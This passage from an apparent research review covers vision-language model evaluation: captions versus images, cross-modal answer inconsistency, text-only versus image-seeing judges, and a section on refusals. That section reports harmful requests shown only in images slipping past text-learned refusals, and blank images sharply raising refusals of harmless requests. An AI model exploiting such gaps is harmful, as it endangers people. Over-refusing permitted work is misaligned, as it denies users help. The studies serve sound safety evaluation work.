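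The captions helped, but the study didn't test any model with the actual images, so it can't show how much the captions lost. For the stronger claim that captions can beat images, it cites 2023 work by Pires and colleagues on another Brazilian exam, where GPT-4 often did better with captions that transcribed the visual content than with the images. GPT-4 is now an old model, and that result may reflect the limits of its vision more than the value of captions.

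Results are similar for mathematical and other reasoning problems. In *Perception-Consistency Multimodal Large Language Models Reasoning via Caption-Regularized Policy Optimization*, Tu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had four sizes of Qwen2.5-VL write captions for a large set of such problems, then gave the captions to a small text-only reasoning model. The reasoning model scored 66.1% with captions from the smallest captioner and just over 75% with captions from the two largest. Tu and colleagues call good captions effective substitutes for images in reasoning. But they give no score for the same problems with images, and they define their captioner as a model that also sees the question, so it can pick out the relevant measurement or partly solve the problem.

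They also found that 51.3% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's errors on a separate mathematics benchmark came from misreading the picture. This suggests that a weak VLM could do better with a caption than with the image because a stronger model has already interpreted the picture to write the caption.

Flood estimates allow a direct comparison between pictures and descriptions. *CrisiSense-RAG* (Xiao, Yin and Mostafavi, 2026) estimated the effects of Hurricane Harvey on 110 ZIP codes around Houston from tweets, emergency calls, rainfall data and past losses. The study ran its system with aerial photographs, with captions of those photographs, and with neither. The table gives the average error for GPT-5-mini in percentage points.

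| | Area flooded | Building damage |
|---|---|---|
| No photographs or captions | 17.5 | 11.1 |
| Captions | 18.4 | 11.5 |
| Photographs | 8.9 | 14.5 |

Captions beat photographs for building damage, but leaving out both was slightly better still. The captions seem to have won by doing less harm. The photographs date from after most of the water had receded, and they are too coarse to show much damage to individual buildings. The system's own rules may also have contributed, since they let a photograph raise the damage estimate but never lower it. For the area flooded, which is easy to see from above, photographs halved the error and captions didn't help at all. (With two Gemini models, the choice between captions and photographs changed the error in flooded area by less than half a point.)

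The most basic difference between these studies and CaptionQA is that CaptionQA compares captions with images, whereas the exam and reasoning studies compare captions with no caption at all or with worse ones. Exam scores also had little room to fall when captions replaced the pictures, because models already answered about two thirds of the questions correctly without the pictures. Yang and colleagues had removed such questions.

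The number of questions per picture also matters. In CaptionQA, a 300-word description has to cover about 50 questions the captioner hasn't seen, while an exam figure usually has only one question. Showing the captioner the question made little difference to accuracy in *BLUEX Revisited*, although those captions were about half as long. Perhaps this is because exam figures, unlike a photograph of a kitchen, contain little that isn't relevant, and much of it is labels and numbers that are easy to put into words.

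To test whether captions can replace images, an evaluator can take a sample of the images and give the same model the same questions, once with the images and once with the captions. The evaluator should compare the scores separately for each type of question, because captions may work well for questions about colour but fail for questions about position, and a combined score would not show this.

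### When the content is the same but the form is not

A model can answer differently from a description than from a picture even when the description leaves nothing out, as when the picture shows only text. Van Sprang, Samson and colleagues (2025), in *Same Content, Different Answers*, gave 15 models the same questions as typed text, as an image of that text, and as a mixture of the two. They counted only the questions whose letters and digits the model could copy from the image without error. The share of these questions on which a model gave the same answer in all three forms still ranged from 6.6% to 90.7% across models.

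The lowest figure belongs to a tiny model that got most questions wrong in any form, so it is little evidence about vision. The highest belongs to GPT-5-mini, which scored 89.3% on typed questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and 87.8% on images of them. Although those averages are almost equal, across all the tests its answer changed with the form on nearly one question in ten. Not all of this is due to the switch between text and image, since in a second test changes to the colour or resolution of the image could also decide whether an answer was right.

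A picture of text is an odd sort of picture, though. Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *SEAM*, used subjects that have both a written notation and a visual one. A chess position can be a string of characters or a drawing of the board, and a molecule can be a formula-like string or a diagram. Music and networks of points and lines also have both. The benchmark has 3,200 questions with four options each. These are the accuracies of two of the 21 models:

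| | GPT-5, text | GPT-5, image | Claude Opus 4.1, text | Claude Opus 4.1, image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 71.0% | 74.6% | 80.6% | 71.8% |
| Chemistry | 91.0% | 75.8% | 94.5% | 85.1% |
| Music | 80.6% | 34.3% | 58.1% | 34.8% |
| Networks | 79.1% | 68.4% | 97.4% | 39.4% |

Text usually wins, but by amounts that vary from subject to subject, and GPT-5 does slightly better with a drawing of the chessboard. A string that encodes a chess position is awkward for a language model, which may split it into pieces that don't match the chessmen. (The match between the two forms isn't quite perfect either, as the string records castling rights that the board doesn't show.)

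GPT-5 gave the same answer to the text and image versions of a problem 62.7% of the time. It scored 80.4% with text and 63.2% with images, so if its success in one form were unrelated to its success in the other, both answers would be right 0.804 × 0.632 = 51% of the time. They would match on a wrong answer another 0.196 × 0.368 ÷ 3 = 2% of the time, assuming three equally likely wrong options. The observed agreement is only about 10 points above this 53% total. A correct answer to the text version is therefore weak evidence that GPT-5 will get the same problem right as a picture.

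*TokenSwap* (Hua, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) tested something closer to ordinary use by replacing some of the words in 1,516 MMLU questions with pictures of the things they name, such as playing cards or a petrol tank. All 42 models did worse with the pictures, by between 4.2 and 47.4 points and by 19.6 on average. The average drop was 10.1 points for models trained to reason at length and 25.5 for the rest.

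Most of the drop in accuracy came from difficulty working out what the pictures showed. Replacing the words with images of the same words lowered accuracy much less than replacing them with pictures of the objects did. Longer input was not the cause, because adding blank images to the original text changed accuracy by no more than a point.

The pictures may not have conveyed the same meaning as the words. Two people who tried to pick out the intended concept for 213 of the pictures succeeded 92.0% and 89.2% of the time. Questions had an average of 4.6 pictures, so an error rate of 10% would leave nearly four in ten with at least one picture that a person might misread, although the rest of the sentence would often help. Hua and colleagues did check that Gemini 2.0 Flash could answer every question when captions replaced the pictures. But they also kept only questions that this model got right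 as text, with no such condition for the picture version, which biases the comparison towards text. The average drop therefore probably overstates the effect of presenting the same content as pictures, but these flaws are unlikely to account for all of it, given how much the models differed on the same questions.

The evidence suggests that no fixed discount for each model converts its text score into an image score. Eight models took both SEAM and the TokenSwap test. Those with high accuracy on one tended to have high accuracy on the other, but the size of a model's gap between text and image scores on one test was unrelated to its gap on the other (correlation −0.03). Eight models is a small sample, but an evaluator would need much better evidence than this to apply a discount from one test to another.

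Researchers don't yet agree on why it matters whether a model gets a picture or a description. Van Sprang and colleagues found that models are more consistent when their internal representations of matching text and images are more alike. In *Understanding Cross-Modal Inconsistency through Representation Subspaces in Omni Models*, Cho and Park (2026) compared audio and images and found that the internal signals that predict disagreement are not the ones that change the answer.

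The form of the output may matter too. In *Can Unified Generation and Understanding Models Maintain Semantic Equivalence*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked seven open models that can both write and draw to answer 2,164 questions, once in text and once by drawing an image with the answer written in it. Correctness scores ranged from 11% to 84% for text, and none was above 1.3% for images. The paper attributes this to a failure to carry meaning from one form to the other, which is hard to believe as a full explanation because the best score was only 11% even when the researchers supplied the answer and asked the models only to draw it. Models that can't draw words legibly would fail this test even if they knew the answers. Qwen-Image, a separate image generator, supports the paper's view better, since it scored 48% when it only had to copy an answer and 6.5% when it had to find one. The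 study included no closed models, some of which draw text much better.

### Refusals and pictured danger

A parent might send a photograph of a bottle labelled as an adult-strength painkiller and ask, "How much of this should I give my two-year-old?" The words are harmless, so a safe reply depends on the picture. Models learn many of their refusals from text, and may therefore miss dangers that appear only in an image.

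Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, combined 472 harmful aims with three kinds of written request and eight image conditions, and counted refusals from ten open models. When the text stated the harmful request outright and there was no image, the models refused 79% to 99.6% of the time. Adding a harmful picture barely changed the refusal rate for most models. The main exception was Qwen2.5-VL-7B, whose rate fell from 90.7% to 76.9%.

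Refusals were much less consistent when the text was neutral and only the picture was harmful, with rates from 10% to 93%. Refusal rates rose to between 62% and 100% when the image contained the harmful request in words. InternVL3.5-8B, for example, refused 92% of direct requests, 58% of neutral requests with a harmful picture, and 89% of harmful requests written in the image. These models seem to respond mainly to harmful language, whether it is in the text prompt or the image.

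The size of the effect calls for some caution. A neutral question about a disturbing photograph differs from an explicit demand for help with a crime, and the photograph may not make the harmful aim clear. The study counted refusals rather than dangerous replies, so some of the compliance may have been reasonable. The difference between the pictures and the words in images is also partly a difference in information, as when the caption left out the cup's position.

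For a safety case study in *Modal Aphasia* (2025), researchers trained versions of Janus-Pro, a model that can write and draw, to refuse requests for pictures of a forbidden subject. When a request used a rare expression for the same subject, only one of the trained models ever refused. The refusals had become tied to the usual wording.

If models refuse more reliably in text, one remedy is to turn the picture into text. *Eyes Closed, Safety On* (2024) proposed this to protect multimodal models. The safety habits a model learned from text can then apply to the picture's contents. But this can only work if the description mentions the danger, and "a hand holding a small white bottle" doesn't mention the painkiller.

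Safety tests can have the opposite flaw. If the parent had written, "How much of this adult-strength painkiller should I give my two-year-old?", a model could have responded safely without the photograph. *VLSBench* (2024) found this kind of leak in existing multimodal safety benchmarks, whose questions often revealed the danger that only the picture was supposed to show. The leak explains why safety training on text alone had appeared to work about as well as training on images and text together. The researchers built a benchmark of about 2,200 image-question pairs without the leak, and on these, training with images worked better. A model can do well on a test with the leak by using the text alone, so a good score is weak evidence that it notices danger in images.

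Merely attaching an image can change how often a model refuses. This complicates testing for a leak by removing the images and attributing the remaining refusals to the text. In *The Uncontrolled Variable*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) sent models harmless requests on sensitive subjects, with and without a blank white image. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 12% of them as plain text and 63% with the blank image. GPT-4o-mini's refusal rate rose from 12% to 46%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash's did not increase. The image hardly affected refusals of requests on everyday subjects on three of the four commercial models. Longer input was not the reason, since Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model that showed the same effect, refused no more often when the researchers padded the text with filler of the same length as the image.

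A described scenario can't reproduce this effect because it has no image attached. The text version of a safety test may therefore overstate or understate how often a model refuses with real images, depending on the model. To find out whether a picture's content matters, an evaluator should compare the picture with a blank image, an unrelated image, and no image. Zhang and colleagues used only blank images and simple drawings, so the size of the effect with ordinary photographs is unknown.

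### What a described scenario can show

An evaluator could describe the painkiller case in text: a parent holds up a bottle of adult-strength painkiller and asks how much to give a two-year-old. If the model suggests an unsafe dose, better vision would not fix the problem. If it warns the parent, it can apply the relevant rule when the danger is stated. This test may be enough to assess the model's knowledge or values, but it doesn't show that the model would read the label in a photograph, recognise that the label matters when nobody mentions it, or give the same warning after doing both.

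Yang, Xu and colleagues, who presented moral dilemmas as short texts, as captions and as pictures, used a design that can help to separate these possibilities. Applied to the painkiller, the evaluator would give the model a careful written description, the model's own caption of the photograph, and the photograph itself. The pattern of results suggests where the problem lies:

- A model that fails all three versions probably has poor judgement about medicine and children.
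- A model that passes only with the careful description probably missed the label, or saw it and left it out of the caption.
- A model that passes with its own caption but fails with the photograph was able to extract the danger, so its behaviour depends on the form of the input or on being asked to describe the picture first.

The last pattern is the only one that a text-only test is certain to miss. Telling its two explanations apart requires another run, in which the model describes the photograph and then answers with the photograph still present.

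Sometimes a description is the right thing to test with. In some systems, one model captions each image and passes only the caption to a second model, which makes the decision. A test of the second model should use the captions that the system produces. A careful description by a person who already knows where the danger is would make the system look safer than it is.

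## Can a judge that never sees the image grade answers about it?

An evaluator can also show the picture to the model under test and give the judge only text. The judge then has to decide whether an answer fits a picture it has never seen. It can do this well if the text contains the information needed to grade the answer, and evaluators have often assumed that it does.

### Captions, object lists and answer keys

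Liu and colleagues established this method in 2023 to test LLaVA, their open VLM. GPT-4, which accepted only text at the time, wrote a reference answer to each question from the photograph's captions and object coordinates, while LLaVA answered from the photograph. Using the same captions and coordinates, GPT-4 then scored both answers from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and detail. Across 90 questions about 30 photographs, LLaVA's score was 85.1% of the reference's.

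Liu and colleagues called the reference answers an approximate upper bound, but Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*, report scores of about 110% on the reasoning questions for versions of LLaVA that they trained with human feedback. A score above 100% means only that GPT-4 rated those answers higher than its own. Length may be part of the reason, since Sun and colleagues note that models trained this way write longer answers, which automatic judges may favour.

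*MM-Vet* (2023) also uses GPT-4 to grade open-ended answers. In its successor, *MM-Vet v2* (2024), GPT-4 receives the question, the correct answer and the model's answer. For MMHal-Bench, a set of 96 questions that tests for hallucination (invented content), Sun and colleagues gave GPT-4 a human-written answer and the names of the types of object in the picture.

Judges that accept images have partly replaced these set-ups. On Liu and colleagues' test, known as LLaVA-Bench, *Fighting Hallucinations with Counterfactuals* (2026) shows the picture to GPT-4V, and *Finding the Correct Visual Evidence Without Forgetting* (2026) shows it to GPT-4o. For MMHal-Bench, however, the second paper still has GPT-4o grade from object annotations and a human answer instead of the picture.

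### Errors in both directions

Suppose a photograph shows a woman on a bench with a large black dog, and an umbrella leans against the bench. The caption is "a woman sits on a bench with her dog". One model correctly answers that there is a woman, a dog and an umbrella. Another incorrectly answers that there is a woman with a small white dog.

A judge that sees only the caption may mark the umbrella as invented because the caption doesn't mention one. The caption does mention a dog and doesn't rule out a small white one, so the wrong answer passes. Changing the judge's instructions doesn't help. If told to reject everything the caption doesn't mention, the judge fails both answers, and if told to reject only contradictions, it passes both.

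A better judge model wouldn't help either, because any text-only judge has to treat all photographs with the same caption alike. If an answer is correct for a share *p* of those photographs, a judge that always rejects it is wrong *p* of the time, and one that always accepts it is wrong 1 − *p* of the time. No text-only judge can have an error rate below the smaller of the two. If 20% of the photographs with this caption show a small white dog, the lowest possible error rate on that answer is 20%. *MM-Vet v2* grades everything five times because GPT-4's grades vary, but averaging reduces only that variation, not this error.

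Strict judges also penalise detail. If a caption covers 60% of what an answer might mention, the judge will mark an average of four details as invented in an answer with ten true details, and fewer than one in an answer with two. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that short or evasive answers can score high on MMHal-Bench. When they added yes/no questions to LLaVA's training data, its MMHal-Bench score rose from 1.3 to 2.0, but its LLaVA-Bench score fell from 81.0 to 30.4. The model had probably learned to answer in a word or two, which gave it little chance to invent anything but made it much less helpful.

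*Understanding Alignment in Multimodal LLMs* (2024) reports that GPT-4, grading answers on MMHal-Bench, both marked correct answers as hallucinations and missed real hallucinations. While comparing two models, the researchers checked 96 cases by hand and disagreed with GPT-4's verdict in 21 of them. In one case, a model answered that a picture showed four people: a man, a woman and two children. The reference answer gave only the number, and GPT-4 marked the reply as a hallucination. In another, the picture showed the inside and the outside of a backpack, but the model described a top view and a side view. GPT-4 missed that the model had made up the side view.

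Sun and colleagues reported that GPT-4 agreed with people in 94% of cases about whether an answer contained a hallucination. But they chose the questions so that one version of LLaVA would hallucinate, and they measured agreement on answers from that version and one other model, so a judge that called every answer a hallucination might also have agreed with people often.

The 2024 researchers then switched to GPT-4o and gave it the picture along with the reference text, which reversed some conclusions. When they trained LLaVA 1.6 on 5,000 examples from the VLFeedback dataset, its score fell slightly under the text-only judge (from 2.95 to 2.92) but rose under the judge with the picture (from 2.75 to 3.00). The picture may not be the whole reason, since the judge model also changed, and differences this small on 96 questions could be noise.

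### The same judge with captions and with images

A cleaner comparison keeps the judge and changes only what it receives. Ahmed and colleagues did this as part of their work on whether models notice that an image is blank or is the wrong one for the question. Their judge, GPT-5.5, gets the question, the model's reply, a caption of the image that the model actually saw, and a note of whether that image was blank or wrong. It then answers four yes/no questions:

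- Does the reply give a substantive answer?
- Does it acknowledge that the image is blank, missing or unrelated?
- Is it about what the image really shows? (The judge skips this one for blanks.)
- Does it describe the subject of the question as if it were there?

A reply counts as a mirage if it describes the absent subject as present, or if it neither acknowledges the problem nor describes the image shown. Each caption is a single phrase of at most 12 words that names the kind of image and its main subject, except for blank images, which get a stock caption. A VLM wrote nearly all the captions, and a person checked only a small share.

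Ahmed and colleagues then ran the same judge, with the same questions and rule, on the images themselves for 1,500 replies from their development set and 12,000 from a held-out set.

| | Replies | Same verdict | Kappa | Mirage only with captions | Mirage only with images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development set | 1,500 | 98.0% | 0.960 | 17 | 13 |
| Held-out set | 12,000 | 97.9% | 0.951 | 162 | 93 |
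| – blank image | 4,000 | 99.8% | 0.993 | 4 | 5 |
| – wrong image, same field | 4,000 | 95.5% | 0.910 | 113 | 66 |
| – wrong image, other field | 4,000 | 98.3% | 0.962 | 45 | 22 |

Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for what chance alone would give:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

On the development set, the judge called about half of the replies mirages in each run, so chance alone would produce 50% agreement. Kappa is therefore (0.98 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50) = 0.96.

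In the held-out disagreements, the judge called 162 replies mirages only when it had captions and 93 only when it had images. Details missing from the captions would produce this imbalance. If a reply correctly describes something in the wrong image that the caption leaves out, the judge may conclude that the reply isn't about that image. With blank images, which have no details to leave out, the disagreements were almost even. But captions had only a tiny effect on the results, raising the measured mirage rate by at most 0.8 percentage points, from 44.2% to 45.0% for the original model.

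Captions did so well here because the judge needed very little information from them. The reply alone shows whether the model identified an image as blank. Judging whether a reply describes the wrong image mostly requires knowing that the image was, say, a whiteboard when the question was about a CT scan. It also helped that each caption described the image the model had received, which was often not the one the question was about. Agreement was lowest when both images came from the same field, where short captions distinguish them least well. The comparison left out replies to valid images, so it doesn't show that a 12-word caption would be enough to grade a diagnosis.

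High agreement between two runs of one judge doesn't show that the judge is right. Two people looked at the images and labelled 420 replies, and a third settled their disagreements. The kappa between these labels and the caption-based judge's was only 0.63. With the sample weighted to match the full set of replies, the judge labelled 39% as mirages and the people labelled 25%. Part of this gap arises because the judge's rule counts garbled replies as mirages. When the researchers applied that rule to the human labels too, kappa rose to 0.84.

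The judge also rated two alternative versions of the trained model as worse than the original, while the people rated both as better. (The paper's main text says that the human labels preserved the ranking of the five versions, but its appendix shows that this was true only of the best two.)

Still, a short caption seems to be much better than none. GPT-4o-mini's agreement with the human graders rose from a kappa of 0.47 when it read only the reply to 0.79 when it also had the question, the caption and the four yes/no questions. Some of that gain may have come from the more careful questions rather than the caption.

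### Judges with longer descriptions

A more detailed description might also allow a text-only judge to grade quality. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024) had models score answers about images from 1 to 5 and compared the scores with their own ratings. On about a tenth of the data, they also tried replacing the image with a detailed description. The table gives each judge's correlation with the human scores.

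| Judge | No image or description | Description |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 0.299 | 0.435 |
| Gemini | 0.108 | 0.120 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.223 | 0.154 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.151 | 0.054 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.126 | 0.060 |

With the images, GPT-4V's correlation on the full data was 0.490, so the description seems to have recovered much of what it lost without them. Chen and colleagues conclude that language models could judge multimodal tasks if they had comprehensive descriptions. Their evidence is weak, because almost all of the gain came from GPT-4V, which is a vision-language model. The three text-only models did worse with the description than without it, perhaps because they struggled with the longer prompt.

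Chen and colleagues also had the judges choose the better of two answers. Leaving out ties, GPT-4V agreed with the human choice 77.3% of the time when it had the image, 87.8% when it had the description, and 86.8% when it had only the answers. The description therefore added one point, and the rest of its lead over the image probably comes from the smaller sample. If a judge can predict people's choices this well from the wording of the answers, the test is a poor measure of whether it knows what the picture shows.

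These models are old, and no one seems to have published a replication with judges from 2025 or 2026. Later benchmarks have added harder cases, more fields, video, and audio, but *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) points out that these benchmarks don't critically examine how reliable VLM judges are.

### When the people checking the judge see only text

Evaluators often defend a text-only judge by showing that it agrees with people, but sometimes those people haven't seen the original material either.

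Selvakumar, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Audio-Visual Large Language Models Really See and Hear?*, asked models to describe what they saw and heard in 500 video clips, half of which had a soundtrack from a different clip. The judge, Qwen3-32B, compared each description with reference captions and gave it one score for sound and one for the picture. Two graduate students checked the judge by rating 200 of the descriptions, and their ratings correlated well with its scores (0.816 for sound and 0.732 for the picture). But the students worked from the same text as the judge and never saw or heard the clips.

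Suppose a clip shows a bird, the reference caption leaves it out, and a model mentions it. The judge and the students all rate the description only against the reference, so they will mark the bird as an error. Their ratings could agree perfectly and still be wrong about the clip. The correlations show that the judge compares two texts much as people do, which is worth checking, but they don't show that the references are accurate and complete, or that a higher-scoring description is a better account of the clip.

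The judge's instructions, whose rubric the students also learned, show how this problem could arise in practice. In one worked example, a model's answer mentions a car engine and the wind outside, while the reference mentions only the engine. The example deducts points for the wind as a hallucination, although a microphone in a moving car might well pick up wind.

The references do have some independent basis. People wrote the sound captions, five for each clip. GPT-4.1 wrote the picture captions, and the team reviewed them and made corrections where they thought it necessary. The study's main result is that the average sound score of Qwen2.5-Omni, the primary model tested, fell from 60% on the original clips to 23% on those with swapped soundtracks. Gaps in the references probably can't explain such a large drop, because the sound captions for both sets of clips come from the same dataset.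 But such gaps could easily explain a difference of two or three points between models.

Studies can avoid this problem by having the raters examine the original material, as Ahmed and colleagues did. Their kappa of 0.63 is less impressive than a correlation of 0.816, though the two measures aren't directly comparable. But it is much better evidence about whether the judge's verdicts are true.

### When a text-only judge is good enough

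A judge can usually grade a short answer without seeing the image if someone who has seen it wrote down the correct answer. For example, if the question asks for the total on an invoice, the judge only has to check whether two numbers match.

A long description is a poor substitute for such an answer key, because its writer may not have anticipated the question. One LLaVA-Bench photograph shows an open fridge, and its description lists the contents from left to right but gives one yogurt's flavour as unknown. One question is whether the fridge contains strawberry yogurt. LLaVA answered yes, which Liu and colleagues count as a mistake because the fridge contains yogurt and strawberries separately. A judge with only the description couldn't rule out that the unknown yogurt was strawberry.

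The answer key also has to be right and allow for other acceptable answers. This is a problem even for POPE, a very simple benchmark of yes/no questions about whether an object is in a photograph. *Understanding Alignment in Multimodal LLMs* reviewed 100 replies that POPE marked as wrong and found that the key was wrong or debatable in about 20% of cases. Some depended on whether a truck counts as a car. At that rate, a model that scores 87% would be losing two or three points because of the key.

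When answers are longer, a text-only judge can still apply a coarse criterion, such as whether the model noticed that the image was blank. It is a bad choice for checking every detail in a long description, or for ranking models that differ mainly in how much detail they give. Giving the judge the image supplies the missing details, though the judge may not use them. With or without the image, the evaluator can correct the judge's overall score using grades from people who saw the images.

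## Does a judge that is given the image use it?

A judge that receives the image can check an answer against it, but it may still decide from the text. Evaluators can test for this by removing the image and measuring how much the judge's accuracy falls, as they do with models that answer questions.

### How much accuracy the image adds

*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* applies this test to judges that choose the better of two answers to a question about an image. A verdict is correct if it matches the human choice, so tossing a coin would score 50%. The researchers define an image reliance score:

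image reliance score = accuracy with the image − accuracy without it

The study used 7,756 answer pairs from the benchmark in Chen and colleagues' *MLLM-as-a-Judge* and 1,247 from VL-RewardBench, which keeps only cases where several small models make errors.

| Judge | MLLM-as-a-Judge: without image | With | Reliance score | VL-RewardBench: without image | With | Reliance score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
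| GPT-4o | 65.46% | 66.45% | 0.99 | 57.92% | 61.12% | 3.20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64.94% | 66.92% | 1.98 | 53.71% | 56.25% | 2.54 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 90B | 62.46% | 65.28% | 2.82 | 55.44% | 59.46% | 4.02 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 53.32% | 56.21% | 2.89 | 42.63% | 44.76% | 2.13 |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 59.96% | 58.95% | −1.01 | 46.31% | 48.83% | 2.52 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 65.48% | 65.35% | −0.13 | 54.13% | 56.01% | 1.88 |

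The image never added much more than four points, and two judges did slightly better on the first benchmark without it. The researchers conclude that judges are nearly blind to images.

But a score could also be low because the wording of the two answers usually reveals which one people preferred, so even a judge with perfect vision would gain little from the image. Chen and colleagues' results suggest that this happens, since GPT-4V agreed with most of the human choices in their sample when it was given only the answers.

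### When the fuller answer is wrong

The researchers then looked at what the judges respond to in the text. They call an answer more informative if it adds more to a minimal reply, such as explanations, facts, context or examples. GPT-4o decided which answer in each pair was more informative, without seeing the image. People who did the same task agreed with GPT-4o on 91 of 100 pairs from the first benchmark and 94 of 100 from the second.

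This divides the pairs into those where people preferred the fuller answer and those where they preferred the sparser one. Informativeness bias is the difference in a judge's accuracy between the two groups:

informativeness bias = accuracy where people preferred the fuller answer − accuracy where they preferred the sparser one

For GPT-4o on the first benchmark, the bias is 59.0 points. People preferred the sparser answer in 32% of the pairs. Together with GPT-4o's overall accuracy of 66.45%, these figures are enough to derive its accuracy on each group. If *b* is its accuracy on the 32% where the fuller answer is misleading, then

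0.68 × (*b* + 59.0) + 0.32 × *b* = 66.45

so *b* is 66.45 − 40.12, or about 26.3%, and accuracy on the other group is about 85.3%. Both derived values match the ones the researchers report. On a set with equal numbers of each kind, GPT-4o would average 55.8%. The researchers built such a set by removing pairs, and found that judges scored around 55% on it.

The other judges show the same pattern on this benchmark:

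| Judge | People preferred the fuller answer | People preferred the sparser answer | Informativeness bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.3% | 26.3% | 59.0 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 90B | 82.2% | 29.3% | 52.9 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 80.4% | 33.3% | 47.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79.9% | 39.3% | 40.6 |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 68.6% | 39.1% | 29.5 |

When the fuller answer was the worse one, every judge in the table did worse than chance. But a rule that always picked the fuller answer would score about 68% on the whole benchmark, slightly more than the best of the eight judges tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro (67.63%). Because such a crude rule wins, the benchmark can't show much about whether a judge looks at images.

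The size of the bias is also uncertain. The researchers assume that people who prefer the sparser answer do so because it is more correct, but people may also like an answer that is short and to the point. GPT-4o chose which answers counted as fuller, so its judgments helped define the groups on which it was then tested. The human raters' choices are the answer key, so their measured bias is zero by definition, though they may well share some of the bias. Before the tests, the researchers corrected what they considered mistakes in the human labels. In one case, a rater had preferred an answer that counted 27 flags to one that said there were too many to count, although the picture clearly showed far more than 27.

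Length explains part of the effect. The researchers had GPT-4o pad the shorter answer in each pair to within five words of the longer one, without adding information. GPT-4o's bias as a judge fell from 59.0 to 44.6 points, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 40.6 to 33.7. These lower figures may still overstate the bias that length doesn't explain, because padding makes an answer repetitive and gives the judge a new reason to reject it.

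### Ignoring the image or not needing it

If judges were really blind, removing the image would make no difference to any kind of pair. In fact, the reliance score was higher on the misleading pairs than on the others for every model and both benchmarks. The researchers also report that informativeness bias grew when they removed the image, by as much as 18.6 points. They treat these as two pieces of evidence, but they are the same fact. Written out in full, the increase in bias is

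(fuller − sparser, without image) − (fuller − sparser, with image)

where "fuller" and "sparser" stand for accuracy on the two groups. Rearranging the four terms gives the reliance score on the misleading pairs minus the reliance score on the rest.

This identity shows that a judge can use the image a good deal, though not always well, and still have a low overall reliance score. Suppose a judge had a score of 1 on the first benchmark and a difference of 18.6 points between the groups. The image would then raise its accuracy by about 14 points on the misleading pairs and lower it by about 5 points on the other pairs. The two effects would nearly cancel because there are twice as many other pairs as misleading ones.

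Judges also sometimes fail to apply what they can see in the image. In one example from the study, the question asks for the name of a park. One answer correctly says that the name isn't visible, while the other invents a name and claims that it is inscribed on a bench. The judge chose the answer with the invented name. When asked the question directly, the same model replied that the image didn't show the name.

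The study gives several examples like this but doesn't report how common they are. They may not be the whole explanation. When GPT-4o first answered the question itself and used its answer as a reference, its accuracy on the misleading pairs rose only from 26.3% to 31.8%. Either its own answers were often wrong or it often disregarded them.

Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*, took correct responses to questions about images and changed a visual detail, such as a colour, a count or a position, while leaving the reasoning intact. They then measured how often a judge failed to score the altered response below the correct one, a failure they call perceptual judgment bias. They also asked each judge a direct question about the image to check whether it could see what the altered response got wrong.

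| Judge | Ranked the pair correctly | Ranked it wrongly and failed the direct question | Ranked it wrongly but passed the direct question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 69.5% | 14.0% | 16.4% |
| Flex-Judge-VL-7B | 76.6% | 9.4% | 14.1% |

The judges had answered the visual question correctly in more than half of their errors. This is good evidence that failure to perceive the image correctly is only part of the problem. However, a direct question points the model to the relevant part of the image, and some correct answers may have been guesses. Both judges are also small open models, so the proportions could be quite different for the strongest models. Park and colleagues don't report how often the judges answered the direct question correctly when they ranked a pair correctly, and without that figure we can't work out how much perceiving the detail helps.

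Park and colleagues ran a second comparison, in which some of the altered responses had faulty reasoning as well as a visual error. The judges recognised these as worse in more than 80% of cases, but accuracy dropped by over 10% when there was only a visual error. They take this as a sign that judges rely on flaws in the text. This result is weaker evidence than the direct questions, because a response with two errors is easier to reject than a response with one, whatever the judge relies on.

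### Planted flaws

Altered outputs make a good test of judges because the evaluator knows what is wrong with each one. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues, 2026) presents FOCUS, the largest test of this kind, which covers judges of both answers about images and generated pictures. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote good answers to 600 questions, and a related image model drew pictures for 750 prompts. The models then introduced errors, and people checked each one. For example, strawberries in an answer became raspberries, or a shadow in a picture fell towards the light. The checkers judged 992 of the 4,089 altered outputs to be harmless changes that shouldn't affect a score, which leaves 3,097 real flaws of 39 kinds.

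Khan and colleagues tested four judges in three grading formats. In single scoring, the judge rates one output at a time and misses a flaw if it gives the altered output the same score as the original. In pairwise comparison, it sees both outputs and misses the flaw if it doesn't choose the original. In reference grading, it receives the original as a model answer and misses the flaw if it gives the altered output full marks. Some versions add a general rubric (or, for pairs, a set of rules), some ask for separate verdicts on aspects such as visual grounding and completeness, and some do both. The table gives the percentage of real flaws missed, first for answers and then for pictures.

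| Format | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single, plain | 32.3 / 46.2 | 44.1 / 53.6 | 41.6 / 53.1 | 40.6 / 54.8 |
| Single, rubric | 36.6 / 46.2 | 44.8 / 52.3 | 47.6 / 56.3 | 40.8 / 54.2 |
| Single, aspects | 27.8 / 33.0 | 28.2 / 34.0 | 24.6 / 42.2 | 33.3 / 46.5 |
| Single, aspects and rubric | 27.9 / 32.1 | 26.4 / 34.3 | 24.6 / 37.9 | 37.6 / 47.7 |
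| Pairwise, plain | 13.1 / 31.5 | 15.7 / 31.8 | 22.8 / 36.1 | 14.3 / 32.8 |
| Pairwise, rules | 13.3 / 33.8 | 15.3 / 32.0 | 20.5 / 34.5 | 13.6 / 32.4 |
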